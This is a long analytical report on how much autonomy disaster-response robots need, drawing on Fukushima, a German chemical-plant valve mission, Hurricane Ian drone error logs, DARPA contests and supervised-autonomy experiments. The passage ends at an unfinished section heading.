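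On October 2, 2026, TEPCO inserted a robotic arm into the containment vessel of Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi. The arm is 22 meters long, according to Jin's *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* (2026). TEPCO plans to use it for about half a year to cut away rails and cables with water jets and to collect images and 3D data. Removal of fuel debris should resume in 2027 and yield a few grams, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

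These machines appear to have very little autonomy. Arai, then IRID's vice president, assigned plain remote control to investigation robots, remote control with "semi-automatic" functions to debris-retrieval systems, and remote control with automatic functions to maintenance robots. He did not define "semi-automatic," and the 2026 news reports do not describe how control of the arm is split between operators and software. Operators probably choose where the arm goes and what it cuts, while software coordinates the joints, much as it does in a snake robot. A long arm also sways and is hard to control, which favors slow movement whether a person or software is controlling it.

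Other work in the same building also depends on remote operators. Jiji Press reported in *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) that TEPCO began lifting fuel from the Unit 2 storage pool in June 2026, one assembly at a time, with a remotely controlled crane.

This may change before the bulk of the debris comes out. Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium by the end of 2026 to discuss autonomous, AI-controlled robots. Candidates include survey drones and pipe-cutting arms. TEPCO plans large-scale retrieval at Unit 3 in fiscal 2037, so there is time to test them. The plan shows that there is interest in autonomy, but there is no evidence in it yet of how well autonomy works in a damaged reactor.

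In his slides, Arai recommends starting with a simple machine and improving it in steps. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, the robots that succeeded were compact, simple and easy to modify, while a large machine with many functions was never used. The example is too old to show what today's software could do, but the advice fits a site where engineers learn more about the next task from each robot they send in.

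### The valve at the German chemical plant

The chemical plant emergency began with a fire in November 2024. Two weeks later, staff discovered a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas in a damaged reactor. They halted production and kept people about 200 meters away. To make the gas safe, they wanted to feed an inert gas into the reactor, which required turning a valve by at least 45 degrees. Lichtenfeld and colleagues, who reported the mission in June 2026, list several risks. A knock from the robot could have set off an explosion, and so could turning the valve, if sensitive residue had formed inside. Part of the floor might also have collapsed.

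The valve was on an upper level, 1.5 meters above the floor, and the staircase was too narrow for a robot to drive up easily. The team chose a Telemax, a tracked robot compact enough to carry up the stairs. A robot of the same family had been used in a 2022 nuclear exercise described in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022).

The sensor box that the team left behind held a laser scanner, depth and thermal cameras, and computers running mapping and assistance software. It needed Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up in time, and it was not sealed against corrosive air or water. The manufacturer's radio carried only basic video and commands, so the operators had only three cameras and a diagram of the robot's joints.

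The rehearsal had shown that the robot might tip over while reaching up, so the team gave it the longer tool with the rope loop. They marked the tip with yellow tape so that the operators could see it in poor light. They also fastened the tool firmly to the gripper, because dropping it might have detonated the gas.

During the ten-minute drive, the plant employee helping the operators also identified the reactor in the camera pictures. Debris and pipes got in the way of the arm, but the loop caught the lever and the valve opened. The team had also wanted a second view from a drone inside the building, but its radio signal did not get through the walls. Another drone filmed a flow meter from outside, and the footage confirmed that the inert gas was flowing.

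### What the tools and preparation replaced

The team left out several functions that a more autonomous robot might have had, and replaced most of them with either something that made no decisions or a person who knew more than the robot could.

| Possible onboard function | What the team used | What that required |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the reactor and valve | A plant employee watching the video | Someone who knew the plant |
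| Guiding the gripper precisely | A flexible rope loop | A workshop and a known type of valve |
| Preventing a fall while reaching up | A longer tool | A rehearsal that exposed the problem |
| Avoiding obstacles | Lights and very slow driving | Time and skilled operators |
| Coping with a lost link | Two repeaters to make a loss less likely | Roofs within radio range |

The rope loop made the operator's job easier, as shared control would have, but the robot decided nothing more with the loop than without it. As an invented example, suppose a rigid gripper has to be within one centimeter of the right position to turn the lever, while a loop still works when it is five centimeters off. An operator who can place the arm to within three centimeters fails with the gripper and succeeds with the loop. Software that corrected the last two centimeters would also have solved the problem, but the robot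 would then have rated higher on a scale of autonomy.

So the minimum autonomy for a task depends on the tools. If an operator can't do the job by joystick, a designer can add software or make the job more tolerant of error. The springs in Fukushima's water-driven arms serve a similar purpose, since they help the arms survive bumps and so reduce the need to protect against them.

Mechanical solutions usually suit fewer tasks. The loop works on a lever of roughly that shape but would not help much with picking up a sample or turning a small knob. It also took preparation, which was possible because the gas had not yet exploded and nobody was trapped. At the World Trade Center, the crew that lost the Solem had 20 minutes before the crane started again. A team with so little time can use only the tools and software it brought.

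The repeaters are the weakest substitute in the table because they made the link less likely to fail but did not enable the robot to do anything useful if it did. Quince also had a good connection until its cable broke.

### Sufficient but not necessarily best

The mission shows that direct teleoperation was enough to open this valve under these conditions. The robot made almost no decisions, so if the arrangement met the safety requirements, it was close to the minimum autonomy sufficient for the task.

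The method may not have met the safety requirement. Because a failure could have caused an explosion, the people in charge would want the chance of failure to be very low. One success is weak evidence of that, since a method that failed half the time would still have had an even chance of producing it. The rehearsal provided some extra evidence about the reach and the tool, but it did not include the dark, burnt building or the explosive gas.

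A sufficient method may not be the best one. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that automatic driving to a waypoint would have let the operators pay more attention to the surroundings. They also say that stability guidance reduces the risk of tipping and that collision avoidance helps where the cameras miss debris. These are informed expectations, because nobody drove the same route with these functions switched on.

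Collision avoidance was probably the best-justified form of autonomy, because bumping the reactor could have caused the explosion that the mission was meant to prevent. Saving a few minutes on the drive would have mattered little two weeks after the fire, and the longer tool had already removed the need to raise the robot. But the same team warns that research software is often less reliable than commercial software and could itself cause damage. If the software had moved the robot unexpectedly beside the reactor, it might have been worse than having no collision avoidance.

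Losing the Wi-Fi link need not have ruled out this kind of help. A robot can use its own scanner and computer to stop before hitting a pipe, without sending a map to anyone. The team's box needed Wi-Fi to connect with the operators, so without Wi-Fi the robot had to do without the box and all its functions. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest cheap, disposable modules with a few essential sensors to record data and assist operators. Such a module could stay on the robot in corrosive air, and its safeguards could keep working when the radio carries only basic video and commands.

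## Counts of failures and human errors in deployments

A field report covers only one mission or a handful, so to learn what usually goes wrong, researchers have to collect failures from many missions and sort them by cause. Murphy has said for years in talks and interviews, based on one such count, that human error accounts for about half of the failures of robots at disasters. That count is small, and a more detailed one from Hurricane Ian in 2022 suggests a remedy other than giving robots more decisions.

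### Sorting failures by cause and effect

Murphy and her student Jennifer Carlson built a classification of failures that later counts still use. A failure is physical if part of the robot fails, such as a motor or a radio, and human if a person caused it. Human failures include mistakes and slips. A person makes a mistake by choosing the wrong action, such as an unsuitable way to fly a mission, and a slip by carrying out the right action badly, for example by doing a step out of order. A terminal failure stops the robot from completing its mission, and a non-terminal one only delays or degrades it.

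The Solem's loss at the World Trade Center, after its radio link failed, was a physical, terminal failure. The vehicle that snagged its own cable in the Pike River mine is harder to classify, because the operator's steering may have caused the snag. Thierauf and Scheutz point out in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026) that the classification counts errors in design, as well as in operation, as human failures, so the people responsible may have been nowhere near the disaster.

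*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) applied the scheme to 44 failures of ground robots, taken from 13 studies of search and rescue and urban military work. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counted as a failure. The most common physical sources were the control system and the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things. Among human errors, slips outnumbered mistakes. The 44 cases were representative examples, so their proportions are only a rough guide to how often each kind of failure occurs. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies and 15 robot models. One study covered the World Trade Center, another covered the regular use of 13 robots over two years, and the rest were field tests.

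A robot that fails on average once every 6 to 20 hours will usually complete a run into rubble without failing, because most runs are short. If failures come at random at that rate, a 20-minute run has a 2 to 5 percent chance of at least one, and 12 hours of continuous driving has a 45 to 86 percent chance.

### Thirteen failures at 34 disasters

The claim about human error comes from Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* (2014), which documents 34 disasters where crews used ground, aerial or marine robots. She took part in 15 of them. When Texas A&M University (2014) announced the book, it reported that robots had rarely failed and that human error caused over 50 percent of the failures. Murphy told Emergency Management that there were 13 terminal failures, with human error in "about 51 percent" of the cases.

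The 51 percent figure cannot come from 13 failures, since six would be 46 percent and seven would be 54. It would take at least 35 failures, with 18 due to human error, to give a share that rounds to 51 percent. Murphy may have been speaking loosely, or the figure may come from a larger set that includes non-terminal failures. In The Conversation's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies* (2021), she applied it to failures during disaster deployments in general. In her slides for NASA (2015), she extended the review to 44 disasters and attributed 50 percent of the terminal failures to human-robot interaction.

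The figure is roughly half in all these versions. If the true count was seven out of 13, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 29 to 77 percent, so the difference between 46 and 54 percent is too small to base a policy on.

The figure is also a share of failures, not of missions. Thirty-four is the number of disasters, and one disaster can involve several robots and dozens of runs. Without the number of runs, nobody can calculate how often operator error ends a mission. The collection may also be incomplete, since iRevolutions (2015), a blog on humanitarian technology, quotes the book's warning that there is "no guarantee that all deployments have been recorded." Crews that lost a robot through their own error may be the least willing to report it.

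Murphy puts most of the blame for the human errors on designers. She told Emergency Management that when she reviewed the errors, she concluded that the interface had not given the user the information needed for a better decision. A fire department that reads "51 percent human error" might pay for more operator training, when the manufacturer should have added a camera or redesigned the screen. Automating the decision might not help much either, because a designer who misjudged what the operator needed to see could also misjudge what the software needs to sense.

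### When demands exceed the operator's capacity

Even a good interface can fail an operator who has too much to do. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* (2019), offers a model of when this happens. A mission is normal if the crew is used to everything about it. It becomes "off-normal" when at least one of five things changes:

- the robot, including its sensors and software;
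- the mission or the way of carrying it out;
- the place where the robot works;
- the people, including their roles and skills;
- the place where the people work.

These changes can raise three kinds of demand on the operator. Task demands come from getting the robot to do the job. Perceptual demands come from understanding a distant place through a screen, often from a strange angle. Teamwork demands come from dealing with the robot and with other people, such as an engineer looking over the operator's shoulder. Errors become more likely as the combined demands approach the operator's capacity. The crew at the Midas mine faced all three at once.

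An emergency also lowers C, because operators sleep badly, work long shifts and worry about what will happen if they fail. A bomb squad's robot at Fukushima might open a door and look around, just as it does in its usual work, but its operator would have far less capacity to spare. On a mission that is novel but not an emergency, a rested crew can set its own pace.

Murphy illustrates the model with the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018. Five pilots from her center made 44 drone flights there, often carrying or wearing respirators, beside explosions she describes as deafening. On the first night, one pilot flew in the dark near power lines, using a new thermal sensor and a drone the pilot had not flown for over a month. Electromagnetic interference kept changing the drone's direction, but the flight succeeded.

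Two nights later, a routine mapping mission took three attempts because the drone did not record its pictures correctly on the first two. The team presumed that someone had set up the mapping software wrongly or made an error transferring the data. The next day, another drone hovered instead of climbing to its survey height. Its pilot eventually found that the software still had an altitude limit from a flight on the US mainland. Murphy attributes both problems to exhaustion, reasoning that nothing else had changed. The altitude problem could instead have occurred because the team had moved to a place where a different setting applied.

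At Hurricane Michael later that year, two drones nearly collided. One squad had drawn a mapping area that overlapped the next squad's, and both drones reached the overlap at the same time and altitude. The more experienced squad noticed and aborted its flight.

In the last three incidents, software handled much of the flying, and the known or suspected errors were in the instructions people had given it. Automatic flight had reduced the work at the controls, but the crew still had to draw areas and set limits. The model explains this reasonably well in hindsight, but it can't yet predict how many hours at a volcano are too many, because nobody measured the three demands or the operators' remaining capacity.

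Murphy recommends more autonomy, provided crews use it all the time. She objects to software that takes over only when the operator is worn out, because the operator may not trust the handover, supervising the software adds to the workload, and software good enough to replace a person should be used before a crisis too. The last reason is weaker, because a controller that drives worse than a rested operator may still drive better than an operator who has been awake for 24 hours.

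### Hurricane Ian: 51 errors in 34 missions

*Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres, 2024) gives a much fuller count from the response to Hurricane Ian, which made landfall in Florida on September 28, 2022. The state's drone task force deployed nine squads of experienced pilots, and the paper analyzes the mission logs for the first four days of flying, from September 29 to October 2. All 34 missions in that period were rapid surveys of damage and needs, which makes them easier to compare with one another than the disasters in Murphy's book.

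When the squads returned in the late afternoon, Murphy and Manzini, the task force's data managers, copied the pictures and videos and noted anything missing, unusable or in the wrong format. A mission counted as a success only if incident command received the requested data in time, so a mission with a perfect flight but badly labeled files counted as degraded.

Three of the 34 missions had no recorded human error. The other 31 had 51 errors in total. Four of those 31 missions were never completed, and errors delayed or degraded the other 27. None of the errors directly caused a drone to fail physically.

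Most errors occurred on the ground, with 13 during preparation and 35 after landing. Three occurred during flight. Data from 27 missions arrived with the wrong names, so the data managers had to match the files to missions and rename them by hand. Because most squads returned at about the same time, this work delayed the data that incident command needed for its evening planning. Ten missions lacked a requested file that records the drone's position throughout a video, because the squad had not switched the option on.

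The true number of errors was probably higher. The logs could show a pilot's errors in the air only if they affected the data, so three is a minimum for the flight phase. Other errors may have gone unrecorded because the squads were tired and hungry, and some complained to the task force leader when the data managers asked questions. The logs also can't be used to separate slips from mistakes, because that requires knowing what the person intended. Murphy and colleagues instead divide the errors by activity. Skill errors occur in configuring or controlling the drone, and procedural errors occur in following the rules for tasks, data and safety.

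### Autonomous and manual missions compared

Pilots flew 20 missions autonomously and 17 manually. Three missions included both kinds of flight and are counted in both numbers. The rates below are errors per mission for each kind of flight.

| | Autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 20 | 17 |
| All errors | 26 (1.30 per mission) | 25 (1.47 per mission) |
| Skill errors | 4 (0.20 per mission) | 12 (0.71 per mission) |
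| Procedural errors | 22 (1.10 per mission) | 13 (0.76 per mission) |
| Missions not completed | 3 | 1 |

The overall error rates are close. Autonomous missions had less than a third as many skill errors per mission, but about 45 percent more procedural errors. Autonomy seems to have shifted errors from flying to procedure.

That may be partly true, but the logs can't establish it, because the job determined the flying style and nobody assigned missions at random. Squads inspecting a bridge flew by hand and brought back video, while squads mapping a neighborhood let software fly a pattern and take the pictures. As at earlier hurricanes, manual inspections came first and systematic mapping followed, when everyone was more tired. Procedural errors rose from six in the first two days to 29 in the last two, or from about 0.5 to 1.3 per mission. The mix of squads also changed. Law enforcement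 squads had no recorded errors in the first two days and 22 in the last two.

Wrongly named files are also hard to attribute to autonomy, because the squad names them after the drone has landed. Murphy and colleagues doubt that poor training explains these errors, because every squad had practiced the procedures or used them in a deployment within the past year, and each mission came with a paper slip showing the required format. They suggest the cause may be fatigue or a tendency for agencies to fall back on their own routines.

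The gap in skill errors comes largely from one repeated omission. Ten of the 16 errors were failures to turn on the option for recording the drone's position, which Murphy and colleagues associate with manual flights. Without those ten, manual flying has two or three skill errors and autonomous flying three or four, depending on how one of the omissions is classified. Having the option on by default would have removed most of the apparent advantage of autonomous flight, even with pilots still flying every inspection by hand.

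### Three missions lost to a tilted camera

The four missions that failed completely are more informative about supervision. On one manual mission, the squad forgot to turn on recording and then didn't notice that nothing had been recorded when it checked the data after the flight. The other three failures happened during autonomous mapping and had the same cause.

To make a map, the drone has to photograph the ground from directly above. On these three flights, a bug in the flight software moved the camera to the wrong angle after takeoff. The drone then followed the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but all the pictures were unusable. Each failure meant losing a day of data on a large area that incident command urgently wanted to see.

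The pilots could have caught the fault, because their display showed the camera's view the whole time, and the horizon looks nothing like the ground below. Murphy and colleagues fear that the pilots trusted the software too much and assumed that everything was working because the drone was navigating correctly. They describe the human error both as failing to notice the fault and as failing to fly again with another available software package. Someone else could reasonably classify all three missions as software failures, which would leave one mission out of 34 lost to human error alone, instead of four.

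Three failures in 20 autonomous missions against one in 17 manual missions is weak evidence that autonomy made failure more likely. If the control mode made no difference, at least three of the four failures would still fall in autonomous missions more than a third of the time. The three autonomous failures are better evidence about the form such failures take, because supervised autonomy relies on a person who can step in, and three separate crews did not do so.

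### Why these counts don't show that robots need more autonomy

A finding that people cause half the failures doesn't justify automation by itself, because software might have got the same decisions wrong as often. Neither the review of 34 disasters nor the field reports can show how often it would have. According to Murphy's slides, the robots she showed at disasters were all teleoperated. When people make nearly all the decisions, they also make nearly all the bad ones, however well they perform.

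Murphy warns in her slides that drone pilots turned autonomy off during disasters. She argues that autonomy doesn't help if it is unreliable or unpredictable. One of her examples is a program for searching drone pictures after the 2015 floods on the Blanco River in Texas, where 21 people were missing. The program did not cope with a different season and different vegetation. She wants software to state how often it will raise a false alarm or miss something, so that a crew can decide how much to rely on it.

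The errors at Hurricane Ian also had little to do with decisions that more flight autonomy would automate. The remedies in this table are inferences, since nobody tested them at Hurricane Ian.

| Error at Hurricane Ian | Missions | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Files delivered with wrong names | 27 | Software that adds the mission name automatically |
| Position file not recorded | 10 | An option that is on by default |
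| Camera at the wrong angle | 3 | An alarm when the camera is not pointing straight down |
| Mapping mission flown by hand | 2 | A check of the squad's training before assigning the mission |
| Recording left off | 1 | A warning before takeoff |
| Area surveyed without a request | 1 | Confirmation from the task force leader |

A warning or a default setting would barely raise a drone's rating on a scale of autonomy, because the pilot still decides where the drone goes. Murphy and colleagues similarly think that an assistant that helps squads configure the drone, reminds them of the mission's requirements and helps with troubleshooting may be worth more than further flight autonomy. A designer looking for the minimum autonomy therefore needs to analyze the whole job, from the request for data to its delivery, because a drone can fly itself flawlessly and still return with images that don't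 meet the task's requirements, such as pictures of the horizon.

The conclusion might be different for a ground robot in rubble, where driving is much harder than flying over a neighborhood. Better navigation could prevent failures there that a drone in open air rarely has. Nobody has published an equally detailed log of ground robot missions at a disaster. Murphy's count may also soon be out of date, since she was working on a second edition of the book in 2025, according to Donaldson.

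In the largest recent count, Thierauf and Scheutz analyzed reports on 445 dives, up to 2024, by the autonomous research submarine Sentry. It works in the deep sea and typically runs for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Nothing departed from the plan on 253 of the dives. On 168, something did, but Sentry still completed its mission, and the other 24 ended early. In total, 192 dives (43 percent) had some kind of failure, but only 5 percent were aborted. Over about 5,400 hours, that is one dive with a failure every 28 hours and one aborted mission every 225 hours.

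Two language models sorted the failures by cause. They agreed on 68 percent of the classifications, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. Hardware, software, the environment and people all contributed, and none accounted for a majority. Sentry does planned scientific surveys with a regular crew, so these rates are a poor guide to how a robot would do in a collapsed building. But they show that human error persists when a robot steers itself for hours without a pilot. On some missions, the submarine collected data in the wrong places because the planners had entered the wrong points.

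## Experiments and competitions that compare autonomy levels

At Hurricane Ian, the job determined whether a squad flew by hand. In an experiment, researchers can instead send people and robots through the same course repeatedly and change only who makes the decisions. They have done this in test yards, offices and simulators, where conditions are much milder than in a real disaster.

### Two DARPA contests

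In a contest, many teams face the same course, but each brings its own robot. In June 2015, 23 teams competed in Pomona, California, in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the Fukushima accident had inspired. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a small vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The operators could not see the course from where they sat.

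DARPA deliberately degraded the communication link between operators and robots. While a robot was indoors, a very slow connection stayed open, but camera pictures and other large files came through only in short bursts, with gaps of up to about half a minute. Operators could not steer by joystick through such gaps, so they typically chose an object or approved a plan, and the robot then carried out the movement by itself. The rules set a rough lower limit on autonomy, because a robot that needed a new picture before every movement would have stood still for much of its hour.

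Three robots completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels wherever it didn't have to walk. This solved much of its balance problem mechanically, just as the rope loop at the German chemical plant reduced the need for precise control. Many other robots fell, and only Carnegie Mellon's got up again without anyone lifting it. Operator errors led to some of the falls. On the first day, MIT's robot fell out of its vehicle after an operator made a mistake while switching it from driving to getting out. Christopher Atkeson, whose team from Carnegie Mellon and Worcester Polytechnic Institute also competed, concluded that operators were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures.

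In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, held in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021, one operator per team supervised a group of robots that had an hour to search for 40 hidden objects, such as backpacks, drills and mannequins. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five meters. Each team could submit only 45 reports, and a false alarm used one up, so operators had reason to check the robots' detections before submitting them.

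The winning team, CERBERUS, tied at 23 objects with a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and won because it had scored its last point earlier. The ranking is poor evidence about autonomy levels because the teams also differed in their robots, sensors and radios. CSIRO's experience with its own robots is better evidence. Its operators could choose direct teleoperation, sending a robot to a marked point, full autonomy or "directed autonomy," and the team found directed autonomy most effective. In this form of supervised autonomy, the robots divide the exploration among themselves, while the operator can assign a task or mark an area as a priority.

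### The same robot team with and without direction

CSIRO and Monash University later tested how much the operator contributed. Their study, *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2025), is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a search team needs a person to direct it.

The researchers first reviewed four one-hour runs that their team had staged in natural caves in Queensland after DARPA canceled its cave event because of COVID-19. The robots and their operator found 16 of 44 objects, and the operator drove a robot by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours. Because the operator had intervened so little, it seemed possible that the robots could manage without one.

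The main experiment consisted of twelve 30-minute runs over three days at a CSIRO test site with ramps, rocks, stairs, dark areas and dead ends. Each run had 16 hidden objects. The search team was usually two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, but one pair of runs had a second Spot. The two operators were experts who had each done about 100 earlier runs. In six runs, the operator could direct the robots in any way. In the other six, the operator launched them and could then only confirm or reject the objects they reported.

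| | Operator directs | No direction |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance traveled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

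With direction, the team found nine more objects and covered about 11 percent more ground. But the operators were slower to deal with what the robots had found, and they reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort. In a search for people, waiting a few minutes to look at a picture could matter as much as slower driving. There were too few safety events to compare.

The operators rarely drove the robots themselves. Directed autonomy accounted for 70 percent of mission time and undirected autonomy for 12 percent. Robinson and colleagues give two figures for teleoperation, 7.6 percent and 1.25 percent of mission time, without explaining the difference. The operators said they took over mainly to save time, to get a robot through a tight spot or to send it somewhere promising.

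### Why the gap may be smaller or larger than it looks

Much of the difference in coverage seems to come from a tight gap left by an obstacle the researchers had added to the second course. In one undirected run, a robot got through the gap but generated no new task on the far side, so a section of the course remained unexplored. The operator said that driving the robot a little past the obstacle, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. In the other five pairs of runs, the two arrangements had roughly equal coverage.

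The lead in objects is also uncertain. A difference of nine out of 96 would be borderline statistically significant if each object were found or missed independently, but one stuck robot can miss several objects in the same area. In one pair of runs, the directed team reached 15 objects 11.5 minutes sooner, but in another, both teams found all 16 and the undirected team finished four minutes sooner.

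Part of the directed runs' lead may have come from how and when objects were identified rather than from where the robots went. An operator who was directing could correct a robot's mistake about what an object was or where it lay, but the rules barred such corrections in the undirected runs. One operator said he had saved at least one point this way. Two objects in another undirected run didn't count because the team identified them after time was up.

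The order of the runs also affects the comparison. Each session began with a directed run, followed by an undirected run on the same course, so the operator had already seen the course and most of its objects when the undirected run began. This could not help the operator steer the robots, but it could help confirm what the robots found, which may partly explain the shorter review times. Another possible reason is that the operator had nothing else to do in the undirected runs.

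The undirected robots had more human help than a robot on a fully autonomous mission would. A person decided which detections were real, because the detection software raised so many false alarms. Staff placed the radio relays beforehand, so the robots never had to decide where to drop one or what to do far out of radio contact. Safety staff carrying emergency stops walked behind every robot. One operator said he worried less because they were there, so the reported workload is probably lower than it would be in a real search.

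The experiment therefore mostly compared two ways of deciding where to search and which path to take. It included no runs under direct teleoperation, which was how crews drove every ground robot in the earthquake and building-collapse reports. The undirected team found 84 percent of the objects, which might be enough for an inventory of equipment but not for a search for missing people. Each course contained only one mannequin, so the results are weak evidence of how well either arrangement finds people.

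Both operators said the robots were more capable than they had thought before watching them. One admitted that the robots had covered the last course "quicker than I did." He also recalled a cave run in which operators who didn't trust the software took over and rolled the robots, an example of intervention causing the kind of failure it was meant to prevent.

### Switching between driving and supervising

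Manolis Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham studied variable autonomy with one robot and one operator. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues used a simulated maze of 11 by 13.5 meters. In one condition, people drove the robot with a joystick. In another, they clicked on a map and the robot drove to that point by itself. In the third, they could switch between the two with a button.

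The researchers impaired each way of driving in a different part of the maze. In one area, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, so that it navigated badly. In another, they handed the operator cards showing pairs of 3D shapes and asked whether the shapes matched. The operator had to give the cards priority over driving, as a robot driver might have to when a commander asks a question.

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) let both the operator and the software switch control between operator and robot. The software compared how fast the robot was approaching its goal with how fast it should have been. If the robot fell far behind, the software switched control. It made an exception when the robot was reversing, since an operator may have a good reason to back up.

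The table gives averages for one trip through the course. Participants rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means a harder task.

| Experiment | Who drives | Time | Collisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze, 23 people | Operator, by joystick | 430 s | 2.4 | 48 |
| | Robot, to marked points | 484 s | 0.6 | 35 |
| | Operator switches | 414 s | 0.6 | 41 |
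| Same maze, 16 of the same people | Operator switches | 419 s | 0.6 | 44 |
| | Software switches | 392 s | 0.8 | 29 |
| | Either switches | 374 s | 0.4 | 33 |
| Real robot in offices, 12 people | Operator, by joystick | 366 s | 0.3 | 39 |
| | Operator switches | 328 s | 0.1 | 26 |
| | Either switches | 350 s | 0.1 | 30 |

In the first experiment, switching was only 16 seconds faster than using the joystick, but it cut collisions by about three quarters. Most joystick collisions happened while people were driving and doing the cards at the same time. People found it easiest to let the robot drive to marked points, but this was the slowest method.

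Software switching looked even better in the second experiment, but practice may explain much of that. The 16 participants had done the operator-switched version seven months earlier, and the researchers reused those results. When both the operator and the software could switch, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on an average trip, and for four people it started none.

The real-robot experiment is fairer because the order of the conditions varied between participants. They steered the robot through a corridor and two offices, looking for a toy meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. A box missing from the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces confused the laser scanner, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office. Participants were clearly faster when they could switch autonomy levels themselves than when they had only the joystick. When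 the software could also switch levels, their time fell in between and was not statistically distinguishable from either. With 12 participants, that result doesn't rule out a real improvement or slowdown. Chiou and colleagues also report that the operator and the software sometimes competed for control.

These experiments are good evidence that trained people can tell when to hand over the driving, but weaker evidence of how much a rescue crew would gain from doing so. The researchers deliberately included areas where either the operator or the robot would drive badly, so switching was bound to help anyone who noticed the problem. The robot also drove on flat floors with a complete map. In rubble, the operator's attention and the robot's sensors may fail at the same time, leaving neither able to drive well.

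### Whether it takes an expert to improve on the robot

Both of CSIRO's operators were experts, but a fire department may not have any. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) reports on 27 people who supervised a simulated tracked robot in four tunnel scenarios. Eleven were novices, eleven knew robotics but not this system, and five were experienced. The robot explored by itself and ran into problems the researchers had planned, such as jamming in a narrow tunnel or circling back through one it had already explored. Participants could help only once per scenario, by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot covered.

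The robot achieved more coverage with help from experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often before the robot had a chance to free itself, and some of their waypoints sent it back into trouble. They were about as confident as the experienced participants, although only 19 of the 27 people rated their confidence.

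In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with people supervising it. Its only serious mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants caught this. Each could set only one waypoint, which probably made the result worse, since anyone who had used theirs earlier could not intervene again. In a real mission, a novice could try again and might learn from the first attempt.

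The study included only five experienced people, so it can't establish precisely how much training is enough. But its results suggest that the benefit of supervised autonomy depends on the supervisor. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. To do that, the robot would need an additional onboard function to recognize when it is stuck.

### An exercise with no autonomous functions

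None of the experiments so far involved a robot arm, although closing a valve or moving a dangerous object may be the whole purpose of a mission. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* reports on a five-day exercise at KHG, the German nuclear industry's emergency organization, whose robots had no autonomous functions. Robotics researchers took the operators' places after some training. A second, smaller robot followed the main one and filmed it.

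In the main mission, the trainee opened a door with a wire loop, drove up a steep ramp, picked up an object the size of an AA battery and put it into a shielded container. The robot then had to get out and close the door. Three trainees took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed extra help, and a safety spotter inside the mock-up, who would not be there in a contaminated room, had to talk the operator through getting the robot out.

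The researchers blame the strain of manually controlling the robot and its arm through narrow camera views, and recommend variable autonomy. The exercise provides better evidence for their explanation than for their recommendation, because nobody repeated the mission with assistance switched on. The trainees were also new to the robot, so professional operators might have needed less time and no help. Several of the researchers, including Chiou, had worked on variable autonomy before and may have been quick to see a need for it.

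### Autonomy wherever possible, with a person as fallback

*MOSAIC*, which reported its results in January 2026, used a simple rule for variable autonomy in which robots act by themselves whenever possible and the operator is the fallback. The robots claim goals from a shared map, and each broadcasts how useful it would be for a given goal so that two robots don't pursue the same one.

The test took place in a snowy Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. Five robots were meant to find and measure rocks and patches of colored sand, but water damage disabled one before the final 40-minute run. The other four completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks, or 82 percent, and the team reports an autonomy ratio of 86 percent.

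The operator was busy 78 percent of the time even though the autonomy ratio was 86 percent. Direct teleoperation took up 31 percent, monitoring 27 percent and troubleshooting 20 percent. Both figures can be right because the ratio is a share of the robots' combined time. An operator who spends half the mission driving or fixing four robots, one at a time, uses only about an eighth of that total. Adding robots that needed no attention would raise the ratio even if the operator worked just as hard.

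Some of the operator's workload came from bad luck. The robot that dropped out was the only one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to place the goals by hand, and another robot's software failed at the start. The operator is the fallback when such failures happen, but had little time to spare. The team recommends adding a second operator just for direct teleoperation.

The run shows that the rule can work with one main operator and several robots, at least for measuring rocks. The team didn't compare the rule with an alternative, such as having the operator assign every task, so the run can't show that it works better. A lunar survey also lacks much of what makes rescue work hard, since nobody is trapped and a robot can make three tries at a rock without doing harm.

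### When the automation fails

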